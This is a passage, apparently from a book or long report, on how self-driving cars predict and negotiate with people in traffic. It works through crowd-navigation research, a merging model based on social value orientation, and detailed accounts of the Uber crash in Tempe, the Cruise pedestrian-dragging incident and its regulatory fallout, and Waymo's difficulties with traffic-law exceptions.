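3. At a distance *d*, the factor is 1 − α exp(−*d*²/2*h*²), where *h* sets how much room people want and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α at 0.99, it is 0.01 for two bodies in the same place, 0.40 at a distance of *h* and 0.99 at three times *h*. Combinations in which everyone swerves slightly now score better than those in which everyone walks straight into everyone else.
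4. The program looks for the most probable combination, and the robot follows its own part of it. The forecast of the crowd and the robot's plan come out of the same calculation.
5. The robot moves a short distance, observes again and repeats the calculation. If somebody refuses to make room, the observations gradually outweigh the assumption of cooperation, and the robot goes round.

The last step seems to have failed, or come too slowly, on El Camino Real. Each moment the bus held its speed was evidence that its driver was not going to yield.

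Trautman tested the method in 488 runs through lunchtime crowds in a Caltech dining hall. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the best version of his program did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A program that predicted people's movements well but did not account for their cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Excessive caution was itself dangerous, and in one run a robot that did not allow for cooperation took such a wide detour that it hit a wall.

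Driving is harder than this robot's task. Cameras on the dining hall's ceiling tracked everybody, and a robot moving at walking pace has much more time to correct a wrong prediction about someone than a car joining fast traffic does.

### A merge in numbers

Joint planning still needs some idea of who is likely to cooperate. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, took one from psychology. A person's *social value orientation* is the weight they give to somebody else's reward compared with their own. It can be written as an angle φ:

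*utility = cos φ × (own reward) + sin φ × (other's reward)*

Suppose a car needs to merge in front of a driver who is already in the lane. She can hold her speed or slow down. In this example, the rewards are invented. If she holds her speed, she gets 10 and the merging car, which has to wait, gets 2. If she slows down, she gets 7 and the merging car gets 9.

| φ | Type of driver | Utility of holding speed | Utility of easing off | Prediction |
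|---|---|---|---|---|
| −45° | Competitive | 5.7 | −1.4 | Holds speed |
| 0° | Egoistic | 10 | 7 | Holds speed |
| 45° | Prosocial | 8.5 | 11.3 | Eases off |
| 90° | Altruistic | 2 | 9 | Eases off |

The two choices are equal when tan φ = 3/7, or at about 23 degrees. Any driver above that angle lets the car in.

Suppose the same woman is driving a bus, with passengers standing and a timetable to keep. Braking is now worse for her, and her own reward for easing off drops from 7 to 1. The tipping point rises to tan φ = 9/7, or about 52 degrees. At 45 degrees she now gets 8.5 for holding her speed and 7.1 for easing off, so she keeps going. She is as considerate as before, but yielding brings her less reward. This is one way to understand Google's correction about large vehicles.

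The software estimates another driver's angle by predicting a path for each possible angle and checking which one her car is following. Suppose that after a second the egoistic path would put her 2 metres further along than the prosocial one, and she is 0.5 metres past the prosocial position and 1.5 metres short of the egoistic one. On a bell curve with a spread of 1 metre, those distances score 0.88 and 0.32. If both angles seemed equally likely at first, the chance that she is prosocial is now 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.32), or about 73 per cent.

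After making this estimate, Schwarting and colleagues' program chooses an angle for its own car. It then finds a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which each car's plan is the best reply to all the others. Avoiding collisions is a fixed constraint, so the program does not relax it to merge faster. The car carries out the start of its plan, and the program repeats the process from a new estimate.

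They tested the predictions on 92 merges into congested traffic, taken from a government recording of US Highway 101. The baseline program treated other cars as obstacles that kept to their lanes. Compared with that baseline, allowing for interaction but assuming that all drivers were egoistic reduced the mean squared error in predicted positions by 5 per cent. Using the best single angle for each driver in each merge reduced it by 18 per cent, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25 per cent. Because these errors are squared, a 25 per cent reduction means that the typical distance between predicted and actual positions fell by about 13 per cent. The improvement was useful but modest, and companies have since moved on to large models that learn how drivers interact from recorded traffic.

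The recordings also cast some doubt on the idea that the angle measures personality. In the merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe most fully, the driver in the lane looked egoistic after two seconds and more prosocial after five, when he dropped back to leave a gap. Once the other car was in, he closed the distance and looked egoistic again. His personality probably didn't change twice in a few seconds, so the angle seems to measure what a driver is willing to do at that moment, which is the information the merging car needs.

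Another finding helps explain the trouble with the bus. In a simulated merge, the program's estimate was poor until the two cars began to affect each other, then quickly became accurate. Until drivers have a reason to react, their driving doesn't show how they will. Human drivers edge forward a little to see how the other driver responds, but this works only if they are ready to stop.

### What the videos recorded

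The negotiation also depends on how well other people can predict the car. Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction, wanted to know how people and self-driving cars got on, but the companies published very little, so he turned to YouTube. According to Vice's *Driving is social, autonomous cars aren't, argues computer scientist*, he collected 93 videos. Most showed Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system, and nine showed Google's cars. In *The Social Life of Autonomous Cars* (2017), Brown argued that until every vehicle drives itself, self-driving cars must not only be safe and efficient but also understand human drivers and interact naturally with them.

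Brown and Laurier (2017), in *The Trouble with Autopilots*, used such videos to study how drivers communicate through the way their cars move. Other road users read meaning into almost everything a car does. A car seems to be claiming its turn when it edges forward at a junction and giving way when it hangs back. A gap that a computer leaves for safety can look like an invitation to pull in. People respond as if a driver meant these signals, even though the software may not have been signalling anything. Brown and Laurier recommended making an autopilot's actions easier for both the person in the car and other drivers to understand.

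In 2023, Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen published a larger study, analysing 18 hours of film from 70 YouTube videos shot by enthusiasts trying out the cars. University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one of their examples. A family of four is standing at the kerb of a residential street with no crossing. A self-driving car approaches and slows, and the two adults wave it on. It stops beside them anyway for 11 seconds. The family reasonably concludes that it is letting them cross and steps into the road just as the car starts moving. They jump back onto the pavement, and the passenger rolls down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

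The car stopped to avoid hitting the family and then drove at them. Its software apparently didn't recognize that the wave meant "you go first", or account for how people waiting to cross would interpret an 11-second stop. Most drivers would have understood both without thinking. An oncoming driver who waves at someone stuck behind a double-parked van relies on the same understanding.

The study found that the cars had particular trouble working out when to give way and when to go. In The Conversation's *Driverless cars stopping dead seems to be a default setting* (2024), Brown writes that the cars in his recordings most often responded to an unusual situation by halting in the road. A halted car blocks the street and is a hazard if it is in front of a fire engine, though engineers may regard halting as neutral. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of crashes involving self-driving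 cars in California, in which human drivers had run into the back of the car 57 per cent of the time, often after it did something they had not expected. Constant yielding also invites abuse, because pedestrians who learn that a car will always stop can walk out in front of it whenever they like.

These videos show how misunderstandings happen but not how often, because people upload strange behaviour more readily than uneventful trips. Brown's team also had no matching collection of videos of human drivers, who misunderstand each other too. The researchers could see what the cars did, but could not check what their software had detected or predicted. Google supplied that information itself for the bus collision, which makes this minor accident unusually informative.

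### Four-way stops in 2026

Brown has since filmed self-driving cars in the United States. Many American junctions have a stop sign on all four sides, and drivers are supposed to go in the order in which they arrived. When two arrive at about the same time, they use small movements to settle who goes first, in a second or so. Brown says in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) that self-driving cars were still struggling with this. They drive up, stop, and take a very long time to decide. Sometimes they finally move off just as another car does, then stop again. Both the delay and the second stop leave the other driver wondering whether they are going.

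His colleague Hannah Pelikan found a similar problem by riding self-driving shuttle buses and filming what happened around them. A sudden stop may technically be the safest move, but it frustrates people in a hurry and confuses those who can't see the reason for it. She points out that human interaction has no "time-out mode". Everybody nearby still has to respond when a driver stops to think.

This is evidence that the difficulty has lasted, but it doesn't show that the cars have failed to improve, because neither researcher gives rates. Driverless taxis do cross San Francisco, so they evidently get through its four-way stops eventually. The cars can also press on when they should wait. The empty Waymo that kept trying to squeeze past a lorry outside Rodney Brooks's house would have caused less trouble if it had stayed still.

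Pelikan would like a vehicle to notice when people are making space for it and to accelerate promptly into the gap. That would help at a four-way stop, where a car that responds slowly can miss its chance to go. Accelerating promptly would also make mistakes more harmful. The Lexus in Mountain View moved into a gap that the bus driver had not offered, and it did little damage largely because it was moving at less than 2 miles an hour.

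## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) notes that she was crossing outside a crosswalk. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise the car, but her phone was streaming a television show, and she took hold of the wheel a fiftieth of a second before the impact.

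The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash for twenty months. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The road was dry, the street lamps were on, and the speed limit was 45 miles an hour. The car was on its second lap of an 11-mile route that Uber had mapped and that its test cars had driven about 50,000 times.

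### From first detection to impact

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was 107 metres away. The Volvo was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 44 miles an hour, and later slowed slightly for a planned turn.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Software's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path |
| 5.2 | Other | She will stay where she is |
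| 4.2 | Vehicle | She will stay where she is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | She will travel along the lane to the Volvo's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between staying put and travelling along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | She will stay where she is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | She will travel along the lane to the Volvo's left |
| 1.5 | Other | She will stay where she is, partly in the Volvo's lane. The software plans to steer round her |
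| 1.2 | Bicycle | She is in the Volvo's path and there is no longer room to steer round her. The software holds back emergency braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator takes the wheel, at 39 miles an hour |

### Why the software predicted no crossing

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the software worked out where things were going:

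1. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".
2. Most labels came with a goal. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along that lane.
3. The software combined the goal with the object's tracking history, meaning the positions it had already recorded, and predicted a path.
4. If the label changed, the software ignored the history and started again.
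5. Objects labelled "other" had no goal. The software assumed they would stay where they were, and disregarded them unless they were directly in the car's way.

Each time the label changed, the system therefore treated Herzberg as a new object with no known direction. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the goal that came with it was wrong, because the system predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would travel alongside the Volvo and never cross its path.

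The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and doing so would have helped only if the classification had lasted. It did not assign a goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either, but it could project their path from their speed for as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", meaning people who cross outside a crosswalk.

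Her recorded positions alone would have been enough to predict the collision. She was about 3 metres from the central reservation when the radar first detected her, and about 6 metres from it 1.7 seconds later, as she entered the lane next to the Volvo's. So, roughly:

- 3 metres ÷ 1.7 seconds ≈ 1.8 metres a second, a brisk walk
- 1.8 × the remaining 3.9 seconds ≈ 7 metres
- 6 + 7 = 13 metres from the central reservation, which is inside the Volvo's lane (about 10 to 14 metres)

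The car's stopping distance can be calculated without labelling the object ahead. At that point the Volvo was 74 metres away. Uber allowed its software to brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and to increase the braking by up to 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop, which left about 32 metres to spare.

### The one-second delay

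Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for harder or more sudden braking than the software's limits allowed. When one arose, the software held back braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but no alarm sounded. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after the delay, the car braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

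Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it was worried about false alarms. The worry was reasonable, since a test car that brakes violently for nothing endangers the traffic behind it. But the delay also meant that the car braked least when a crash was certain.

The delay probably mattered less than the late prediction. When the delay began, the Volvo was about 22 metres from Herzberg. If the software had started braking at once, within its limits, the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 miles an hour, because the braking would have taken most of the remaining time to build up. Uber later let braking build up four times as fast. With that setting and no delay, the car would have hit her at a speed in the low 20s, if it had hit her at all.

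### Seeing something and not expecting it to cross

The car's sensors worked well enough. They reported no faults and tracked Herzberg until the impact. The recorded video is dark and shows her only in the last two seconds, but people could see much further than the video suggests. Four nights later, an officer driving the same car saw a colleague, standing in for Herzberg, from 194 metres away.

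The software never identified her as a pedestrian, but a human driver who sees a vague shape moving across the road will slow down before working out what it is. People assume without noticing that anything may cross a road and that a moving object will keep moving however it is classified, but the software was missing both assumptions. Talos, the robot car that hit another in the 2007 Urban Challenge, had a related weakness, because its software treated a car that had paused as a fixed object.

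In Tempe it would have been enough to know that something was there and which way it was going. Rodney Schmidt's claim that a driver has to know what an object is may still be true of his example of a box in the wind.

Pedestrians are expected to use crosswalks, but some cross elsewhere. Arizona law requires those who do to give way to vehicles, but it also requires drivers to take care not to hit them. The nearest crosswalk was 116 metres from the crash. Signs on the central reservation directed people to it, but a decorative brick pattern there looked very much like a footpath. The city counted 66 pedestrians along that stretch one day in June, though a nearby concert had probably raised the number.

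Herzberg's crossing was therefore hardly an edge case. In a statement attached to the final report, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that nearly three-quarters of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and more than 70 per cent happen between junctions. People at Uber had the common sense to expect jaywalkers, but nobody had put it into the software. The company trained its operators with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and operators said they routinely met real jaywalkers.

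The crash is much better evidence against relying on a fixed list of object categories than for the claim that computers cannot cope with rare situations, which it supports only weakly. When each prediction depends on an object's label, the software does worst with things that fit no category or fit two, as a person pushing a bicycle does.

### The operator, the company and the disabled brakes

The NTSB instead named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards her phone, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road as the crash. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

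The Board also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". People are bad at supervising a machine that seldom fails, a problem known as automation complacency, and this operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one, while General Motors' Cruise kept two, according to Fortune (2019). The Board listed two other contributing factors: Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which methamphetamine may have affected by impairing her judgement.

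The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before the impact. In 17 of the simulations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 miles an hour. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, tried the same model of car on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

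The Board convincingly explains why Herzberg died. Developers expect experimental software to fail, which is why they need safeguards, and an attentive operator or the factory brakes would probably have saved her. But the Board's account does not explain why the software could not predict the path of a woman walking across a road. If an ordinary production car from 2017 would have done better, as the Volvo simulation suggests, Uber's software fell well short of what computers could already do. The crash is therefore evidence about one company's design and management, and only weak evidence about the limits of AI.

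### Tracking without a label

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour, with two people in each car and Volvo's braking system left on. The NTSB lists the main changes to the software:

- It keeps an object's tracking history when the label changes.
- It treats crossing the road away from a crosswalk as something a pedestrian may intend to do.
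- It no longer delays emergency braking, and it brakes hard even when it can only soften the impact.

Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a version of the software from September 2018. The new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and started to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. That is a good sign that the repair worked, but it is little evidence that the software would handle other situations, because this was the case Uber's engineers had studied most closely.

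Aurora, a self-driving lorry company that later acquired Uber's self-driving unit, describes a design that depends less on labels (Aurora, 2021). Its software first identifies everything it can, including scenery and exhaust fumes. It then labels whatever remains in the sensor data as generic objects, tracks any that move, and predicts their paths without knowing what they are. The system therefore doesn't assume that an object labelled "other" is stationary.

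Aurora's *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026) describes a later version that also gives each unidentified object an avoidance score based on its size, movement and probable material. A lorry can then drive over a plastic bag but go round a cinder block, which reduces the kind of false alarm that worried Uber. The software can probably distinguish some of Schmidt's boxes from others, but the score doesn't account for the possibility that a child might be inside one.

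On a motorway near El Paso, an Aurora lorry steered round a burnt-out trailer that was partly blocking its lane. The software's training had included nothing like it, and nobody had written a rule for burnt-out trailers, so this is closer to broad generalisation than Uber's repair was. But Aurora chose the example and doesn't say how often the software gets such cases wrong.

### Pedestrians and driverless cars in 2026

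The best recent figures on pedestrians come from Waymo. Its cars had covered 271 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, with seven crashes that injured a pedestrian. The company estimates that human drivers would have been in 93 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas.

Chance cannot explain the gap between seven and 93, even though seven is a small count. The upper end of the usual 95 per cent range for a count of seven is about 14, which is still 85 per cent below 93. The estimate for human drivers is less certain. Waymo derived it from police records, adjusted it for the streets where its cars do most of their driving, and raised it because people fail to report roughly a third of injury crashes. Without that last correction, the estimate would be about 63, and Waymo's count would still be 89 per cent lower. Independent researchers have also found fewer crashes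 overall. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites a study that put Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police 68 per cent below that of human drivers, though this figure is not specific to pedestrians.

These counts cannot distinguish good prediction from caution, since either would protect pedestrians. They also leave out near misses, which are often hard to judge. In August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell in a San Francisco crosswalk as a Waymo approached. Her father says the car stopped within 13 feet of her and nearly ran her over, while the company maintains that the car would not have hit her (Maxwell, 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*).

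Keeping an object's history also has limits. In Dallas that same month, a man died after a car hit him, causing him to strike a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A system can't predict such a collision from the pedestrian's past movements alone.

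## The Cruise car that moved off with a pedestrian beneath it, 2023

On 2 October 2023, almost three years before the death in Dallas, a human driver in San Francisco also knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi, which belonged to General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, Cruise, ran over the woman and stopped. It then moved off to get out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

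Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to work out why the car behaved as it did. Cruise (2024) released both reports in one document, but removed much of the technical detail from Exponent's. Stanford CIS (2024), a law-school centre that studies technology, notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Even so, some of Exponent's findings are damaging to Cruise.

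### From the green light to the second stop

Two cars were waiting side by side at a red light to cross Market Street. One was a Nissan with a human driver, and the other, in the lane nearer the kerb, was a Cruise car with nobody in it. The light turned green and both set off towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman began to cross there against her signal. She got through the Cruise car's lane but had to stop in the Nissan's, because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

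| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened | What the Cruise software did |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The woman enters the crosswalk and walks through the Cruise car's lane | Predicts that she will be clear in time, and speeds up to about 13.5 miles an hour |
| −4.8 | She and the Nissan are on course to collide | Predicts both paths, but does not consider that they might meet |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 miles an hour without braking | Holds its speed at about 18 miles an hour, and soon begins to lose track of her |
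| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 metres ahead | Speeds up slightly |
| −0.25 | | Detects something in the lane, brakes and steers right |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 miles an hour, and a front wheel runs over her | Records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops | |
| 1.83 | The car moves off with her underneath | Begins to pull over |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good | |

The software checked whether the woman or the Nissan would get in the Cruise car's way, but not whether the Nissan would hit her. An onlooker who saw a woman standing in front of a moving car and facing away from it would have expected trouble, even without knowing where she would end up.

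Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had begun to brake when she landed, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Exponent also wrote in its summary that the car might have hit her even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That is hard to reconcile with its calculation. The Cruise car covered about 23 metres in the 2.9 seconds between the two collisions. Travelling at 7.9 metres a second and braking at a firm 5 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 6 metres (7.9² ÷ 10) to stop. If it had started braking one second after the first collision, it would still have had about 9 metres to spare.

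A human driver in the same lane would probably have hit her too. Exponent allows two to three seconds for a person to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and just over a second to brake. Even the shortest total, 3.1 seconds, would have been slightly too long to avoid hitting her.

Philip Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is more critical of the driving before the impact in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He objects that the car more than doubled its speed while the woman was still in its lane. The software correctly predicted that she would get out of the way, but speeding up based on a prediction leaves less time to react to surprises. California also requires drivers to take care around anyone in a crosswalk, normally by slowing down.

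### Why the car moved off

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between staying put and pulling over. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over, to avoid blocking traffic. On 2 October it went wrong as follows:

1. The collision system detects a contact and looks up where the software was tracking the object just before.
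2. The car's own body hides most of the woman from the lidar. Only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, is in view, so the software places her beside the car and records a side impact.
3. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. A side impact counts as less severe, so the car has to stop in the outermost lane instead.
4. The car is already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there. But the edge of the lane has the wrong label on the car's map, so the software looks for somewhere else to stop.
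5. A twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moves off. It reaches 7.7 miles an hour.
6. The woman's body resists the movement and a front wheel spins. The software registers a mismatch between the wheels as a fault and brings the car to a halt. Without the fault, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

In Tempe, Uber's software had failed partly because its label for Elaine Herzberg kept changing. Cruise's collision system treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a person, so labels did not affect its choice of response. The Cruise car moved because its software had misjudged where the person was.

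The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were in view of a left-side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) describes this kind of failure as forgetting and suggests that the car should have waited for confirmation from remote staff before moving.

Anybody watching would have realized that the pedestrian was probably under the car, because she had disappeared in front of its bumper. Babies learn in their first year that things still exist when they go out of sight. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. A member of Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona, who saw video of the collision, reportedly said that "you could see and hear the bumps". The staff connected to the car within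 five seconds, but it was already pulling over. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever did.

The Cruise accident is better evidence of missing common sense than Google's collision with the bus, where the human test driver made the same mistake as the software. But it doesn't show that the missing knowledge is hard to supply, because an engineer could write a rule that the car must not move after hitting a person until somebody has established where that person is. Common sense also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since the Nissan's driver almost certainly noticed the woman on the bonnet and fled anyway.

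### Fire crews and wet concrete

Cruise had reason to want its cars out of the way, because San Francisco officials complained that summer that driverless cars were obstructing emergency crews and blocking streets. A photograph taken that July, in the Bend Bulletin's *Cruise admits to filing false report to sway federal probe* (2024), shows a Cruise car pausing as it tries to drive between two police vehicles with their emergency lights on.

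The city wanted the state to set safety requirements before it let the companies expand, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses taxi services, nevertheless approved a larger driverless service for Cruise on 10 August, in CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023). Three incidents followed within about a week:

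- Around ten cars lost contact with remote staff and stalled in a busy street.
- A driverless car got stuck in wet concrete.
- A Cruise car and a fire engine collided, injuring the car's passenger. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus mentions the first two in his post *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes* and blames edge cases. That explanation fits the concrete fairly well, because fresh concrete is flat and clear of obstacles, much like a road, and a driver avoids it because of the cones, the workers and the wet surface. The explanation fits the stalled cars badly, because anyone who runs a fleet over a radio link should expect to lose the link sometimes.

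Koopman suspects that criticism of stranded cars may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the lane after a collision. This is plausible, though he has no direct evidence. A car can hold up a fire engine if it stops in the lane, or drag someone along the road if it pulls over. Neither default is always right, so the software has to recognise which situation it is in, or request remote assistance if it can't. Waiting five or ten seconds for that assistance would have delayed very little traffic and would probably have prevented the dragging.

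### Was it an edge case?

The day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until the cars could better detect people underneath them or beyond the area immediately around them. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and his chief operating officer decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event and an "edge case". Other staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

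A woman crossed against the light, and a Nissan carried her on its bonnet and roof before she landed in the next lane with one leg in the air. Cruise said this was the first time in more than five million miles of driving that one of its cars had injured a pedestrian.

Cruise's own estimate of the risk makes the crash harder to dismiss. In its recall report, Cruise called the crash a "singular incident" but estimated that the same fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The recall covered 950 cars. If each drove 40,000 miles a year (an assumed figure), the fleet would cover 38 million miles a year, and Cruise could expect between four such collisions a year and one every two and a half years. At the same rate, cars driving the roughly 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive each year would have between 32,000 and 320,000 such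 collisions annually.

Critics say the rarity of the scenario does not excuse the design. Koopman argues that other people's bad driving is a normal part of traffic, and that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. He also told Automotive News that machine learning is "reactive to things that went wrong", according to The Truth About Cars' *Self Driving Probably Won't Improve Until Artificial Intelligence Does*. That criticism applies better to the car's failure to keep track of the pedestrian than to the pullover maneuver, which followed a procedure Cruise had designed.

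Whether a situation is foreseeable depends largely on how broadly it is described. Any engineer who considers what happens when a car hits a pedestrian can foresee that the pedestrian may end up underneath, even though nobody would have listed a woman falling off the roof of a Nissan with her leg raised. A useful test is whether engineers could have specified a safe response without knowing how the situation would arise. Here they could, because the car should stay still however the person got under it. Such a rule is also a practical way around the qualification problem, since it doesn't require a list of all the ways that can happen.

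The test has limits, because any event is foreseeable if it is described broadly enough, and an engineer can't design for a warning as vague as "something unexpected may happen." A broad rule can also create new problems. For example, cars that stayed still after every bump from a shopping trolley would often block streets.

Cruise had already foreseen the general hazard, since its software was supposed to keep the car stopped after hitting a person head-on. The safeguard failed because it needed the person's exact location while the car's body was hiding her from the lidar. How she came to be under the car can fairly be called an edge case, but the term poorly describes the danger she was then in.

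### What Cruise told the regulators

By the morning of 3 October more than 100 Cruise employees had learned of the dragging. Cruise met several public bodies that day, where its staff planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Quinn Emanuel found that connection problems probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The company kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact, even after its leaders knew otherwise.

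The DMV says that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned from another agency that the car had then moved again. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits on the grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information (California DMV, *Order of Suspension*, 2023).

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them. Cruise had left the dragging out of two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. In November 2024 it accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to influence an investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

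Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine, a $1.5 million penalty under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, and $112,500 to the CPUC, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). It also paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist's *Cruise fined $112,500 by CPUC over pedestrian dragging incident* (2024). Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

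### The recall and the end of Cruise's taxis

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in all 950 cars. The update changed the collision detection system, and Cruise said that an updated car would have stayed where it was on 2 October, but did not explain how the new version worked. The recall did not cover the earlier failure to detect that the Nissan was about to hit somebody. As with Uber's repair after Tempe, fixing the known case is little evidence that the software would handle a different one.

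General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis on 10 December 2024. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. The fines were far smaller than that, but without its permits Cruise had been unable to run its driverless service in San Francisco. Waymo kept operating on the same streets, so Cruise's closure is weak evidence that driverless taxis could not work there.

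NHTSA had also been investigating whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) counts 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the person. The agency closed the case in January 2025, citing the recall and the removal of Cruise's software from public roads. Cruise had installed the update in its supervised test cars but never ran it in a driverless taxi service.

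## School buses, dark traffic lights and closed freeways, 2025 and 2026

By October 2025 Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. At that mileage, they met ordinary exceptions in traffic law every day. Between September 2025 and November 2026, three of these exceptions caused the company serious trouble. Its cars drove past school buses that were picking up children, stopped in the road when a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights, and entered freeway lanes that work crews had closed. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus and freeway incidents, but it had to explain them to regulators, so the causes are clearer than usual.

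### Defaults and what overrides them

Some of the defaults in traffic law outrank others, and Dutch legislators wrote the ranking into their code. Consider a driver who reaches a junction in Utrecht:

1. With no signs in view, she must give way to traffic from the right.
2. A sign gives her road priority. Signs override the general rules, so she may go.
3. The traffic light is red. Lights override priority signs, so she must stop.
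4. A police officer waves her through. An officer's directions override lights, signs and rules, so she may go.

Each new fact reverses what the driver should do. A driver who does not notice the officer can follow the rest of the traffic code perfectly and still do the wrong thing.

Henry Prakken, a Dutch researcher in AI and law, used this code as a case study in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017). He examined how far it has the features that have long troubled computer models of law. All of them are easy to find on the road:

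- *Exceptions.* A solid line means no crossing, unless something blocks the lane.
- *Conflicts.* A driver must stay in her lane and must also make way for an ambulance, and sometimes she can't do both.
- *Vague terms.* Dutch law forbids road users to endanger or hinder others, but it sets no figure for how much hindrance is too much.
- *Change.* Legislators amend the code, and a road crew can put up a temporary sign overnight.
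- *Common-sense knowledge.* Someone in a yellow jacket at a junction may be directing traffic or waiting for a friend.

Exceptions and conflicts are probably the easiest of these for a computer to handle. Logicians have been able to represent them since McCarthy's work on "abnormal" cases, and a ranking settles many conflicts once the facts are known. The last item is harder, because a ranking doesn't help a car that has mistaken the officer for a bystander.

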